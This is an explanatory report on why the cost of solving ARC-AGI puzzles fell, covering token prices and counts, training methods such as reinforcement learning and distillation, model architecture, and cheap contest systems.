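Even the 860-fold fall is hard to compare with the yearly rate of 3.22-fold for open-weight models. Over 1.61 years, that rate compounds to about 6.6-fold, and the ends of its interval compound to about 2-fold and 22-fold. Algorithmic progress at those rates would leave at least 40-fold for markup and other causes. But costs fall faster at high scores. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the top GPQA Diamond scores, or about 22-fold a year after the hardware adjustment. Over the same 1.61 years, that would compound to about 140-fold, more than the entire fall that would remain if the preview's tokens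 were worth $8 per million. The 31-fold rate includes closed models, so it also includes an unknown amount of markup.

### A comparison between two models on sale

The fall in cost since the released o3 can be split between token prices and token use without assuming a price. In June 2025, o3 scored 60.8% at high effort for 50 cents per task. If ARC Prize used the price after the cut, that paid for about 62,000 tokens per task, slightly fewer than DeepSeek V4 Flash used to score 89%.

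```
Tokens per task:        62,000 ÷ 71,000    = 0.87
Price per token:        $8 ÷ $0.28         = 29
Cost per task:          0.87 × 29          = 25
```

The whole 25-fold fall came from a lower price per token, while better models raised the score by 28 points. Hardware improving at 30% a year would explain a factor of about 1.35 over those 14 months. That leaves a factor of about 21 for smaller or more efficient models, better serving and lower markups. Measured from o3's launch price, the fall would have been 125-fold, with the extra factor of five due entirely to o3's later price cut.

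The starting score also affects the split. If DeepSeek's model could have reached 60.8% with less reasoning, a comparison at equal scores would also show a drop in token use. ARC Prize has no result for the model at that score, because it reached 84% even at low effort.

### Missing data from providers

Nobody outside the companies can divide the last 180-fold in the table of shares among computation per token, serving efficiency and markup. The model might need 10 times less computation per token and be served 3 times as efficiently at a sixth of the markup (10 × 3 × 6 = 180). It might instead need 30 times less computation per token, with the same gain in serving and half the markup (30 × 3 × 2 = 180). Customers would pay the same in both cases, although algorithmic progress would be three times larger in the second.

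Speed is only a weak clue to a model's size. Smaller models tend to produce tokens faster, but speed can vary within a single model. ARC Prize found that o3-mini and o4-mini each produced more tokens per second at low effort than at medium or high effort, but couldn't establish the exact cause. A provider can also make a large model faster by using smaller batches, which raises the cost per token.

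Open weights remove some of the uncertainty. Anyone can count the operations that DeepSeek V4 Flash performs per token, run the model on rented chips and compare the cost with the list price. Outsiders can't calculate the o3 preview's running cost this way unless OpenAI discloses the model's number of active parameters, the chips it ran on and how much of their capacity it used. Even then, they couldn't calculate a markup, because OpenAI never sold the preview.

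## What changed in the models so that less computation is needed?

The o3 preview used roughly 800 times as many tokens as DeepSeek V4 Flash to reach about 88% on ARC-AGI-1. Most of that reduction in tokens comes from training. Newer models usually find a puzzle's rule in one long attempt, while the preview made 1,024. Developers have also built models that do less arithmetic for each token, which can lower the price per token.

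### Three ways for a scaling curve to move

A better model can change the inference scaling curve in three ways. The curve can shift left, so that every score takes less computation. It can become steeper, so that extra computation adds more points. Or its ceiling can rise, so that the new model reaches scores the old one could not reach with any amount of computation. The table gives invented scores for an old model and three possible successors.

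| Tokens per task | Old model | Shifted left | Steeper | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 40% | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 80,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 160,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |

With the shifted curve, reaching 50% takes 10,000 tokens instead of 40,000, and reaching 60% takes 20,000 instead of 80,000, a fourfold saving at both scores. With the steeper curve, the saving depends on the target score. Reaching 30% takes as many tokens as before, while reaching 60% takes half as many. The higher ceiling saves no tokens at scores up to 60%. At 70%, we can't calculate a ratio because the old model never reached that score.

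Changing a model's reasoning effort changes its score and the number of tokens it uses, but doesn't make it more efficient. The old model's score rises from 30% to 50% when it uses four times as many tokens.

One result per model isn't enough to determine how a curve changed. At 40,000 tokens, for example, the shifted curve and the steeper curve both give 60%. Distinguishing them requires results at several effort levels. Real models also often combine all three changes.

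### What more thinking adds to the same model

Moving along a curve can take far more computation. On one puzzle reported by ARC Prize (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many. This is only one puzzle, though, and ARC Prize identified it publicly, so it presumably comes from a public set that Gemini could have trained on.

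Scores on the semi-private sets give a fairer picture.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Cost ratio | Points per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75% for $0.49 | 87.5% for about $44 | 90-fold | 1.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% for $0.81 | 45.1% for about $77 | 95-fold | 2.1 |

The Deep Think costs are rough, but even a twofold error would change the last column by less than half a point. The o3 preview gained at a similar rate, about 1.6 points per doubling. ARC Prize had to set both a reasoning effort and a number of samples for the preview, so running more attempts in parallel was a second way to use more computation. In June 2025, ARC Prize concluded that combining such methods raises accuracy but sharply lowers efficiency.

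DeepSeek V4 Flash seems to gain more from extra thinking. ARC Prize reports these scores:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 46% |
| High | 87% | 56% |
| Max | 89% | 61.4% |

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the paper on V4 Flash's successor, describes an effort scale from 1 to 100, on which low effort is 50. Settings of 60 to 80 use less than half as many tokens as 100, and 100 uses about 2.5 times as many as 25. If V4 Flash behaves similarly, low effort uses a third to a half as many tokens as max effort. A score of 84% on ARC-AGI-1 would then cost a cent or less per task, and each doubling of tokens would add three to five points on ARC-AGI-1 and ten to fifteen on ARC-AGI-2.

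That slope would be steeper than the preview's, though a five-point difference on 100 tasks could partly be noise. V4 Flash uses its extra tokens to reason for longer, while the preview used them to start over.

How much extra thinking helps also depends on the difficulty of the problems. Raising V4.1 Flash's effort from 25 to 100 added 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, where the model already scored about 90%. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, it raised the score from 25.3% to 65.6%, while the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. Dividing tokens by accuracy gives the tokens used per correct answer:

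```
Effort 25:    29,100 ÷ 0.253  = about 115,000 tokens per correct answer
Effort 100:   86,100 ÷ 0.656  = about 131,000 tokens per correct answer
```

The model solved more than twice as many problems, and each correct answer took only 14% more tokens.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's two releases of late 2025 are a useful test because the company raised its token prices between them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, GPT-5.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14, a 40% rise that Willison called "a rare increase". GPT-5.2 Thinking, the standard reasoning version, scored 86.2% on ARC-AGI-1, up from 72.8%, and 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 17.6%.

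The table compares OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-2. The last column divides the cost per task by the score.

| Model and effort | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high | 6.5% | $0.83 | $12.83 |
| GPT-5, high | 9.9% | $0.73 | $7.37 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 17.6% | $1.17 | $6.65 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, x-high | 52.9% | under $2 | under $3.80 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29.00 |

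The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder, the GPT-5.1 cost from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*, and the GPT-5.2 costs from *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

Since the input and output prices rose by the same proportion, the costs are easy to convert into tokens. Treating the whole bill as output gives:

```
GPT-5.1:   $1.17 ÷ $10 per million     = 117,000 tokens per task
           117,000 ÷ 0.176             = 665,000 tokens per solved task

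GPT-5.2:   under $2 ÷ $14 per million  = under 143,000 tokens per task
           143,000 ÷ 0.529             = under 270,000 tokens per solved task
```

GPT-5.2 solved three times as many puzzles with at most 22% more tokens per task. Some of the gain could come from its higher effort setting, x-high instead of high, but at Deep Think's rate of about two points per doubling, 22% more tokens would add less than one point of the 35-point rise. GPT-5.2 must therefore score higher with the same number of tokens.

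OpenAI argued that GPT-5.2's better token efficiency would lower the total cost of complex tasks despite its higher price. The cost per solved puzzle fell by at least 40%. The cost per attempted puzzle may have risen, since it was $1.17 for GPT-5.1 and between $1 and $2 for GPT-5.2.

This comparison is between runs with different scores. Comparing costs at the same score would require the cost of GPT-5.2 at a lower effort setting that scores about 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2, or 72.8% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-5.1 cost $0.67. GPT-5.2 has five settings, from none to x-high, so a close match may exist. Without that cost, the results can't show whether GPT-5.2 reaches the same score for less money, improves more with each extra dollar, or has a higher maximum score.

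The scores of GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro differ by 1.3 points, which is well within sampling error, but Pro cost at least eight times as much. Pro's output price was $168 per million tokens, so $15.72 paid for about 94,000 tokens, which is in the same range as Thinking's token count. As with o3-pro, the extra cost came from a higher price per token.

On ARC-AGI-2, the cost of scoring about 55% fell 390-fold by the end of July 2026 when measured from GPT-5.2 Pro, but less than 50-fold when measured from the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. DeepSeek V4 Flash at max effort cost four cents per puzzle, which would buy about 143,000 tokens at $0.28 per million, at least as many as GPT-5.2 Thinking used. Nearly all of the fall from GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore came from a lower price per token, as it did between the released o3 and V4 Flash on ARC-AGI-1.

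### What token counts measure

A model can use fewer tokens per correct answer by writing less or by being right more often. GPT-5.2 did so on ARC-AGI-2 mostly by being right more often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates low token efficiency into three causes: the model reaches its token limit before it answers, it gives a wrong answer, or it gives a right answer at unnecessary length. Many of the inefficient models were limited by faulty reasoning rather than wordiness, so shortening their answers would have helped little.

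Token use also differs greatly between models with similar scores. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores accuracy and token use together, calls this difference significant and overlooked. On the hardest thermodynamics problems in *ThermoQA* (2026), Anthropic's Opus averaged about 53,000 output tokens per question, while Google's Gemini used fewer than 3,000 and scored six points lower. The real gap in token use may be smaller, because the study counted thinking tokens only where a provider's interface revealed them.

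Longer answers don't necessarily contain better reasoning. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) maps the steps in models' solutions to logic puzzles and scores how efficiently they lead to the answer. That score was almost uncorrelated with the number of tokens (r = −0.05). Average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest puzzles to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%.

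Hard puzzles produce both long answers and wrong ones, so these figures don't show that thinking longer makes a model worse. A fair test keeps the model and the problems the same and varies only the effort. DeepSeek did this with V4.1 Flash and found that more thinking usually helped.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. DeepSeek's version has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each answer's reward with the average. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answers, so the model can practise on very many problems.

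This training can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a model finds the rule of a puzzle in 2% of its attempts and uses 50,000 tokens per attempt. It then needs 50 attempts on average, or 2.5 million tokens. If training raises the success rate to 50%, it needs only two attempts on average. Even if each attempt becomes twice as long, the total falls to 200,000 tokens, a 12.5-fold reduction. The o3 preview and V4 Flash differ in much the same way.

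DeepSeek's earlier paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), suggests that V4 Flash owes much of its reasoning ability to this later training. Before that training, the V4 Flash base model scored 57.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, slightly below the older V3.2's 60.5%. The finished model scored 94.8% at max effort on a February 2026 competition for advanced students, and 40.8% with reasoning switched off. The tests differ, so these scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but a better base model can't account for the result in mathematics.

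The two DeepSeek papers also give different scores for V4 Flash at max effort. The V4 paper reports 33.0% on Apex for a preview version, while the V4.1 paper lists 58.6% on what appears to be the same test. The later figure probably belongs to an updated version, perhaps the July release that ARC Prize tested. If DeepSeek kept the same base model, further training nearly doubled the score without changing the computation per token. However, the update may have used more tokens per problem, so the training may have raised the model's maximum score without reducing the computation needed to reach a given score.

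*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows that scores on programming tasks rise steadily as reinforcement learning continues. DeepSeek also merged models from separate training runs and used the result to start the next run, which improved both scores and token efficiency.

### Training against overlong reasoning

A model that earns rewards only for correct answers has no reason to stop early. DeepSeek therefore subtracts a penalty for length, which shrinks as the requested effort rises:

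penalty = k(b) × (reasoning tokens ÷ reference length)

k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ)

Here b is the requested effort and b_min is the lowest effort used in training. k₀ sets the penalty at that lowest effort, and τ sets how quickly the penalty shrinks as effort rises. The formula omits a cap on the total penalty for a single answer.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the reference length is 10,000 tokens, k₀ is 0.2, b_min is 25 and τ is 25. The table shows how much two answers would lose:

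| Requested effort | k(b) | Penalty for 5,000 tokens | Penalty for 20,000 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

At effort 25, the longer answer is worth writing only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 30 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points at effort 100. DeepSeek compares answers only with others written at the same effort, so a careful answer at high effort isn't penalized for being longer than a quick one at low effort.

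With the penalty, the model learns where to stop on its curve. The penalty could also shift the curve left, if the model learns to leave out steps that don't help. To prove that, researchers would have to compare it with the same model trained without a penalty. DeepSeek's results do show that the last stretch of reasoning often adds little. On programming tasks, the final step up to effort 100 made the model's work 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for only marginal gains.

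### Distillation from other models

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the method DeepSeek uses, the student generates its own answer. At each position, training moves the student's probabilities for every possible next token closer to the teacher's. This gives the student far more information than a single reward at the end of a long answer.

The training minimises a measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

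D = Σ p_student × ln(p_student ÷ p_teacher)

If there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives each a probability of 50% while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51. D is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, some at different reasoning efforts. It then used more than ten of them as teachers, distilling them into a single model. V4.1 Flash had more than 40 teachers. The teachers were not necessarily larger than the student, although people often think of distillation as shrinking a large model into a small one. Users pay to run only the student. DeepSeek's scores are for the finished models, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from distillation and how much from the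 reinforcement learning that produced the teachers.

### Fewer active parameters

DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In most layers of V4 Pro, the largest model in the series, the router chooses 6 of 384 experts, and another is always active. The arithmetic for each token therefore depends mostly on the number of active parameters, although the memory required depends on the total number.

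| Model | Total parameters | Active per output token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

V4 Flash activates about a third as many parameters as V3.2, which reduces most of the arithmetic per token by a factor of 2.8. Its base model, the version before reasoning training, still beat V3.2's on 17 of the 24 benchmarks DeepSeek compared. DeepSeek credits a combination of the architecture, better data and improved training methods.

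Each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. This gives a rough count for one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle at max effort, leaving out attention:

```
13 billion × 2 × 71,000 tokens = about 1.8 million billion operations
```

A small model can often make up for its size by thinking longer. On reasoning tests, V4 Flash at max effort performed about as well as the much larger V4 Pro at high effort. V4 Flash scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam and V4 Pro scored 34.5%. On an easier selection of Apex problems, they scored 85.7% and 85.5%. V4 Pro activates 3.8 times as many parameters, so V4 Flash can use up to about 3.8 times as many tokens before it needs more arithmetic than V4 Pro.

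Longer thinking helps less with factual knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, V4 Flash scored 34.1% at max effort and V4 Pro 46.2% at high effort. ARC puzzles require very little factual knowledge, which may be why a small model does so well on them for its cost.

### Cheaper attention

Attention is the part of a model that draws on earlier text to produce the next token. In the standard design, the model uses every previous token to produce each new one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. The model's own reasoning is part of that text, so long reasoning takes a lot of computation.

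V4 alternates between two attention designs that need less computation. One compresses every four tokens into a single entry and reads only the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 of them in V4 Pro. The other compresses every 128 tokens into a single entry and reads every entry. Both also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby text usually matters most.

DeepSeek's main efficiency claim is for texts of one million tokens, where *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4 Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation per token and V4 Pro needs 27%. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes only about 71,000 tokens, and each token attends to about half of those on average. V4 Flash's saving on such a puzzle should therefore be much closer to the 2.8-fold that comes from fewer active parameters than to tenfold. V4 Pro activates more parameters than V3.2, so it might need more computation per token on short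 texts.

Compression also saves memory, which matters at shorter lengths too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a main memory store of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4 Flash needs. For a puzzle of 71,000 tokens, that is roughly 63 megabytes instead of 250. A chip can then process more requests at once, which lowers the hardware cost of each one.

### Rival explanations

Three other explanations could account for some of the apparent algorithmic shift: a smaller markup, more computation during training, and exposure to the benchmark.

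A smaller markup is a plausible explanation for falling token prices, but it can't explain why the preview needed 800 times as many tokens, or why GPT-5.2 solved three times as many puzzles as GPT-5.1 with a similar number of tokens. GPT-5.2 cost 50 times as much per output token as V4 Flash. For model size alone to explain that difference, GPT-5.2 would have to activate about 650 billion parameters, 13 times as many as V4 Pro. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many it activates, but differences in markup and serving costs probably account for a good part of the price gap.

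DeepSeek's prices also follow computation only loosely. V4.1 Flash activates 23% more parameters per output token than V4 Flash and needs less memory per token, yet Artificial Analysis lists it at more than four times the price. The newer model has about twice as many parameters in total, so each copy needs more chips. The rest of the difference could reflect a higher markup on V4.1 Flash or an unusually low one on V4 Flash. In the second case, V4 Flash's price of two cents per puzzle makes the fall in computation look larger than it was.

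**Training computation.** Extra training may have paid for part of the saving. OpenAI said it had improved GPT-5.2 across the board, including in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but didn't say how much computation it used. DeepSeek published enough to allow a rough comparison. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens:

```
V4 Pro:       49 billion × 33 trillion  = 1.6 × 10^24
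V4.1 Flash:   16 billion × 45 trillion  = 0.7 × 10^24
```

V4.1 Flash used less than half as much pretraining computation as V4 Pro, yet DeepSeek describes the two base models as comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The claim holds better for coding than for factual recall, where V4 Pro was well ahead. Still, a model that costs less to pretrain and to run is good evidence of better methods or data.

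The later training stages probably used more computation. DeepSeek went from running hundreds of thousands of practice environments at once for V4 to millions for V4.1. It says it used no new algorithms at this stage, and that larger, more varied and more easily checked training tasks account for "essentially all of the observed gains". Some of the computation V4.1 Flash saves when answering questions was therefore used earlier, during training. Users still benefit from the saving, and the cost per task falls further as more users share the training cost.

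**Exposure to the benchmark.** GPT-5.2's gains were very uneven. The table uses the same logit scale as Gundlach and colleagues to compare gains from different starting scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 17.6% | 52.9% | 1.66 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, understanding screen images | 64.2% | 86.3% | 1.26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 72.8% | 86.2% | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.1% | 92.4% | 0.50 |
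| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 31.0% | 40.3% | 0.41 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 50.8% | 55.6% | 0.19 |

GPT-5.2's gain on ARC-AGI-2 was three to four times as large as its gains in science and mathematics. Practice on similar puzzles could explain the difference, and ARC Prize suspects that exposure to ARC data helps current models, though it can't say how much. A general improvement in handling layouts and shapes could also have contributed, since the next-largest gain was in understanding screen images. The smaller gains on the other tests suggest that GPT-5.2 became better at reasoning, but by less than its ARC scores alone imply.

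## How do small and purpose-built systems reach high scores cheaply?

The ARC Prize Foundation's yearly contest on Kaggle caps the computation an entry can use and ranks entries by score. In 2025, the winning system solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.20 per task. In December 2026, the winner scored 91.25% under the same limits. Entrants use small or heavily compressed models and tailor the rest of the system to ARC puzzles. The $0.20 figure excludes much of that work because it happens before the run.

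### The contest budget

An entry runs on four Nvidia L4 chips for at most twelve hours, according to Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. One run covers 240 hidden tasks, 120 of them semi-private and 120 private. Chollet and colleagues give the cost of the 2025 winners as $0.20 per task, which works out at about $1 per chip-hour:

```
4 chips × 12 hours    = 48 chip-hours
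240 tasks × $0.20     = $48
```

The 2026 contest again allowed four chips and twelve hours, so a full run at the 2025 rate would still cost about $48, or 20 cents per task.

While the contest is open, its "public leaderboard" shows scores on the semi-private set, not the public tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Final scores on the private set can be lower. The 2025 winner, NVARC, reported 27.64% on hidden tasks, probably the semi-private ones, but scored 24.03% on the private set.

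The 2026 winner was Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the foundation's 85% target on the private set.

Changes in hardware and provider markups complicate comparisons of commercial prices, but entrants had the same chips in both years and paid no markup. The 67-point rise must therefore come from better models and methods. Some of those models came from outside the contest, because entrants can start from any open-weight model that fits on the chips.

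The contest also suggests that low costs don't depend on providers selling at a loss. In December 2025, scoring 54% on the semi-private set cost $30.57 per task at Google's prices. In 2026, Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.67% on the same set for about 20 cents of chip time per task, roughly 150 times less. Google's margin accounts for part of that gap, but the 20-cent figure doesn't rely on any token subsidy.

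### Training on each puzzle

NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won in 2025 with test-time training, in which a model continues to learn during the test. It built on the system of the ARChitects, a team that had scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set in 2024. The model has at most 4 billion parameters and writes the answer grid directly, without any reasoning text. For each puzzle, a system of this kind goes through four steps:

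1. It turns the demonstration pairs into practice material.
2. It trains the model briefly on that material.
3. It searches for answer grids that the retrained model considers probable.
4. It ranks those grids by how probable they remain when the whole puzzle is transformed, for example by rotating it.

One way to make practice tasks is to hide the output of one demonstration and have the model predict it from the others. A puzzle with three demonstrations gives three practice tasks. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of each, including the original, for a total of 24. Swapping colours adds many more.

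Retraining all 4 billion parameters for every puzzle would be slow, so NVARC uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each large table of weights, W, and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + B × A

A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million numbers. At NVARC's rank of 256, B is 4,000 by 256 and A is 256 by 4,000, so the system trains only about 2 million numbers for that table.

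The search in the third step builds a grid one cell at a time and abandons any branch whose probability falls below a cut-off, say 10%. If the model gives the first cell's colour a probability of 90% and the second cell's colour 80%, the branch has a probability of 72% and the search continues it. If a different colour for the second cell had a probability of 10%, that branch would have a probability of 9% and the search would drop it.

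Before the contest, NVARC had trained the model on 3.26 million puzzle samples, many of them synthetic. Nguyen and Trinh tried to improve the released model with more data. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised its average semi-private score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better scheduling across the four chips raised it to 33.06%. Their own synthetic puzzles didn't help, even when they used all 95,993. Scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a two-point difference between single runs could easily be chance.

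### Very small networks

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is much smaller than NVARC's model. Its network has 7 million parameters, about 1/40,000 as many as DeepSeek V4 Flash. It works on three things: the puzzle x, a draft answer y and a set of working notes z, which are numbers rather than words. The same network revises the notes several times, then the answer, and repeats the cycle:

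```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:    z ← network(x, y, z)
    then once:         y ← network(y, z)
```

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) applies one network repeatedly, which gives it many steps of computation with few parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, both on public evaluation tasks.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and no prior training at all. It starts from random values on every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. Its guiding principle is minimum description length, which favours the explanation that takes the least information to write down:

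description length = bits for the rule + bits to correct its mistakes

Suppose a puzzle's grids take 1,000 bits to write out cell by cell. A 200-bit rule that reproduces them exactly has a description length of 200 bits. It is better than a 50-bit rule that needs 400 bits of corrections, which has a description length of 450 bits. CompressARC stores its rule in a neural network's parameters and adjusts them to minimize the total description length, without searching through a list of candidate rules.

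CompressARC scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that a puzzle took about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. At 45 cents an hour, the rental price of the faster RTX 5090 in the next example, each puzzle would cost 15 cents. CompressARC avoids the cost of pretraining but probably costs more per puzzle than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 89% on the harder semi-private set at two cents per puzzle.

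Learning from many puzzles at once is far cheaper. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by mvakde, describes a small transformer, the standard design for language models, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a rented RTX 5090. The 67 cents covers both training and answering the 400 tasks in the public evaluation set, or about 0.17 cents per task. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

An earlier version had scored 27.5% for $2, which mvakde's post about it, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, described as 333 times cheaper than TRM. That implies TRM cost about $670, a thousand times as much as the newer model, which had a similar score. The saving came from a more modern network, a better training algorithm, faster code and fewer altered copies of each puzzle.

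The developer also removed parts of the system to see what they contributed:

| Version | ARC-AGI-1, public set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44% |
| Cell positions as one long line instead of grid coordinates | 24% |
| No separate learned code for each puzzle | 24% |
| A separate training run for each puzzle | 20% |

The last row matches CompressARC's score, so training on all the puzzles together accounts for more than half of the result. Training them together also makes the cost per task hard to interpret. Solving one more puzzle the same way after training could require another run, which would cost up to 67 cents rather than 0.17 cents. Critics raised the same objection, and mvakde now reports the total cost instead.

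In the experiment, a network without recursion matched TRM's score, so recursion may not explain TRM's success. mvakde also objects to the count of 7 million parameters for TRM, because it leaves out more than 100 million additional weights trained as embeddings, which are learned codes that the network looks up.

### Searching for a program

AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for a short program that explains each puzzle's grids. It keeps a population of candidate programs, changes them at random and favours those that compress the data best, much as CompressARC favours short descriptions. Hand-written pattern detectors guide where it searches first.

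AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks (13.33%), using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task, less than 1/5,000 of the 2025 contest winners' cost. This figure assumes that an hour on one processor costs only about 0.4 cents. At ten times that price, AlexNot would still cost less than a twentieth of a cent per task. The third-place team in 2025 had a similar score, 12.64%, but on the private set.

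AlexNot finishes all 240 contest tasks in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the twelve hours for another system. Combined with NVARC's model, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, so the gain is about 2.6 points, little more than the usual variation between identical runs. That is thin evidence for Case and Danger's conclusion that the combination beats either part alone.

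Poetiq's software also relies on repeated checking, but a commercial language model, whose weights stay fixed, proposes the solutions. ARC Prize calls such a procedure a refinement loop. The system generates a candidate, tests it to get feedback and prompts the model for a better one, repeating until the candidate seems right.

Testing a program on the demonstration pairs gives useful feedback, but a program that passes can still be wrong. In the invented puzzle about spreading colours, a program that finds the first coloured cell and fills its row would pass both demonstrations but fail on the test grid, which has two coloured cells.

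Poetiq's loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 and raised the cost per task about 38-fold, which is a little over five doublings. Each doubling added about 4.4 points on average, roughly twice the gain per doubling from Google's Deep Think mode on the same test.

The loop can also be cheap if it uses a cheap model. Poetiq reported scoring over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per task with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The Decoder notes that this result was on public tasks, and that Poetiq found many models do much worse on the semi-private tasks.

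### A large model on four small chips

By late 2026, contest entrants could run a refinement loop around a strong open-weight model within the 20-cent budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of such a system, which scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. The system runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model. Frieder gives its size as 176 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Trinh, who used the same model, give 125 billion, with 6 billion active per token.

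Either way, the model is far too large for the contest machine in its usual form. Each L4 chip has 24 gigabytes of memory, or 96 in total:

```
176 billion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 8    = 352 gigabytes
176 billion parameters ×  3 bits ÷ 8    =  66 gigabytes
```

**Pruning.** Frieder first removed some of the model's experts. Nguyen and Trinh explain how to choose which ones with a published method. For each expert, the method averages this product over the tokens that the router sends to it:

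importance = router weight × size of the expert's output

Nguyen and Trinh cut each layer from 512 experts to 384 and then to 296, removing the lowest-scoring experts first. An expert's score is its average weight multiplied by its typical output size. An expert with a weight of 0.5 and an output size of 2 scores about 1.0, so it is kept longer than one with a weight of 0.1 and an output size of 4, which scores about 0.4. Choosing which experts to remove only by how often the router used them lowered accuracy.

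Pruning matters because the chips have to store the text of every attempt in progress as well as the model. Nguyen and Trinh had room for 0.55 million tokens with the full set of experts, and 1.96 million with 296 experts and a more compact store. If an attempt runs to 60,000 tokens, this raises the number of attempts that can run at once from 9 to 32.

**Three-bit weights.** Frieder then stored the experts' weights in three bits, which can represent only eight values. Such coarse rounding damages a model, so Frieder trained the rounded version to imitate the original's outputs. Accuracy may not reveal all the damage. A second paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, on quantized coding agents, found that even four-bit weights can change how an agent uses its tools and how it fails without lowering its final score.

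Several copies of the model work as coding agents on each puzzle, in separate workspaces. Each one writes a program for the puzzle's rule, runs it and corrects it. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed grids. The agents run on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

An agent pauses each time it runs a program, and the server may then discard its stored text to make room. If an agent with 50,000 tokens of history pauses 20 times, the server could have to reprocess a million tokens. Frieder changed the serving software to keep each session's state during pauses and move part of it to the machine's ordinary memory.

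For speculative decoding, Frieder trained the small drafting model on the agents' own past work, which it can predict well because agents often repeat code. *AgSpec* (2026) also uses this repetition, drafting text by looking up what the agents have already written. It made coding agents 2.27 to 4.37 times as fast when the server handled one request at a time. The gain would probably be smaller in the contest, where the chips handle many requests together.

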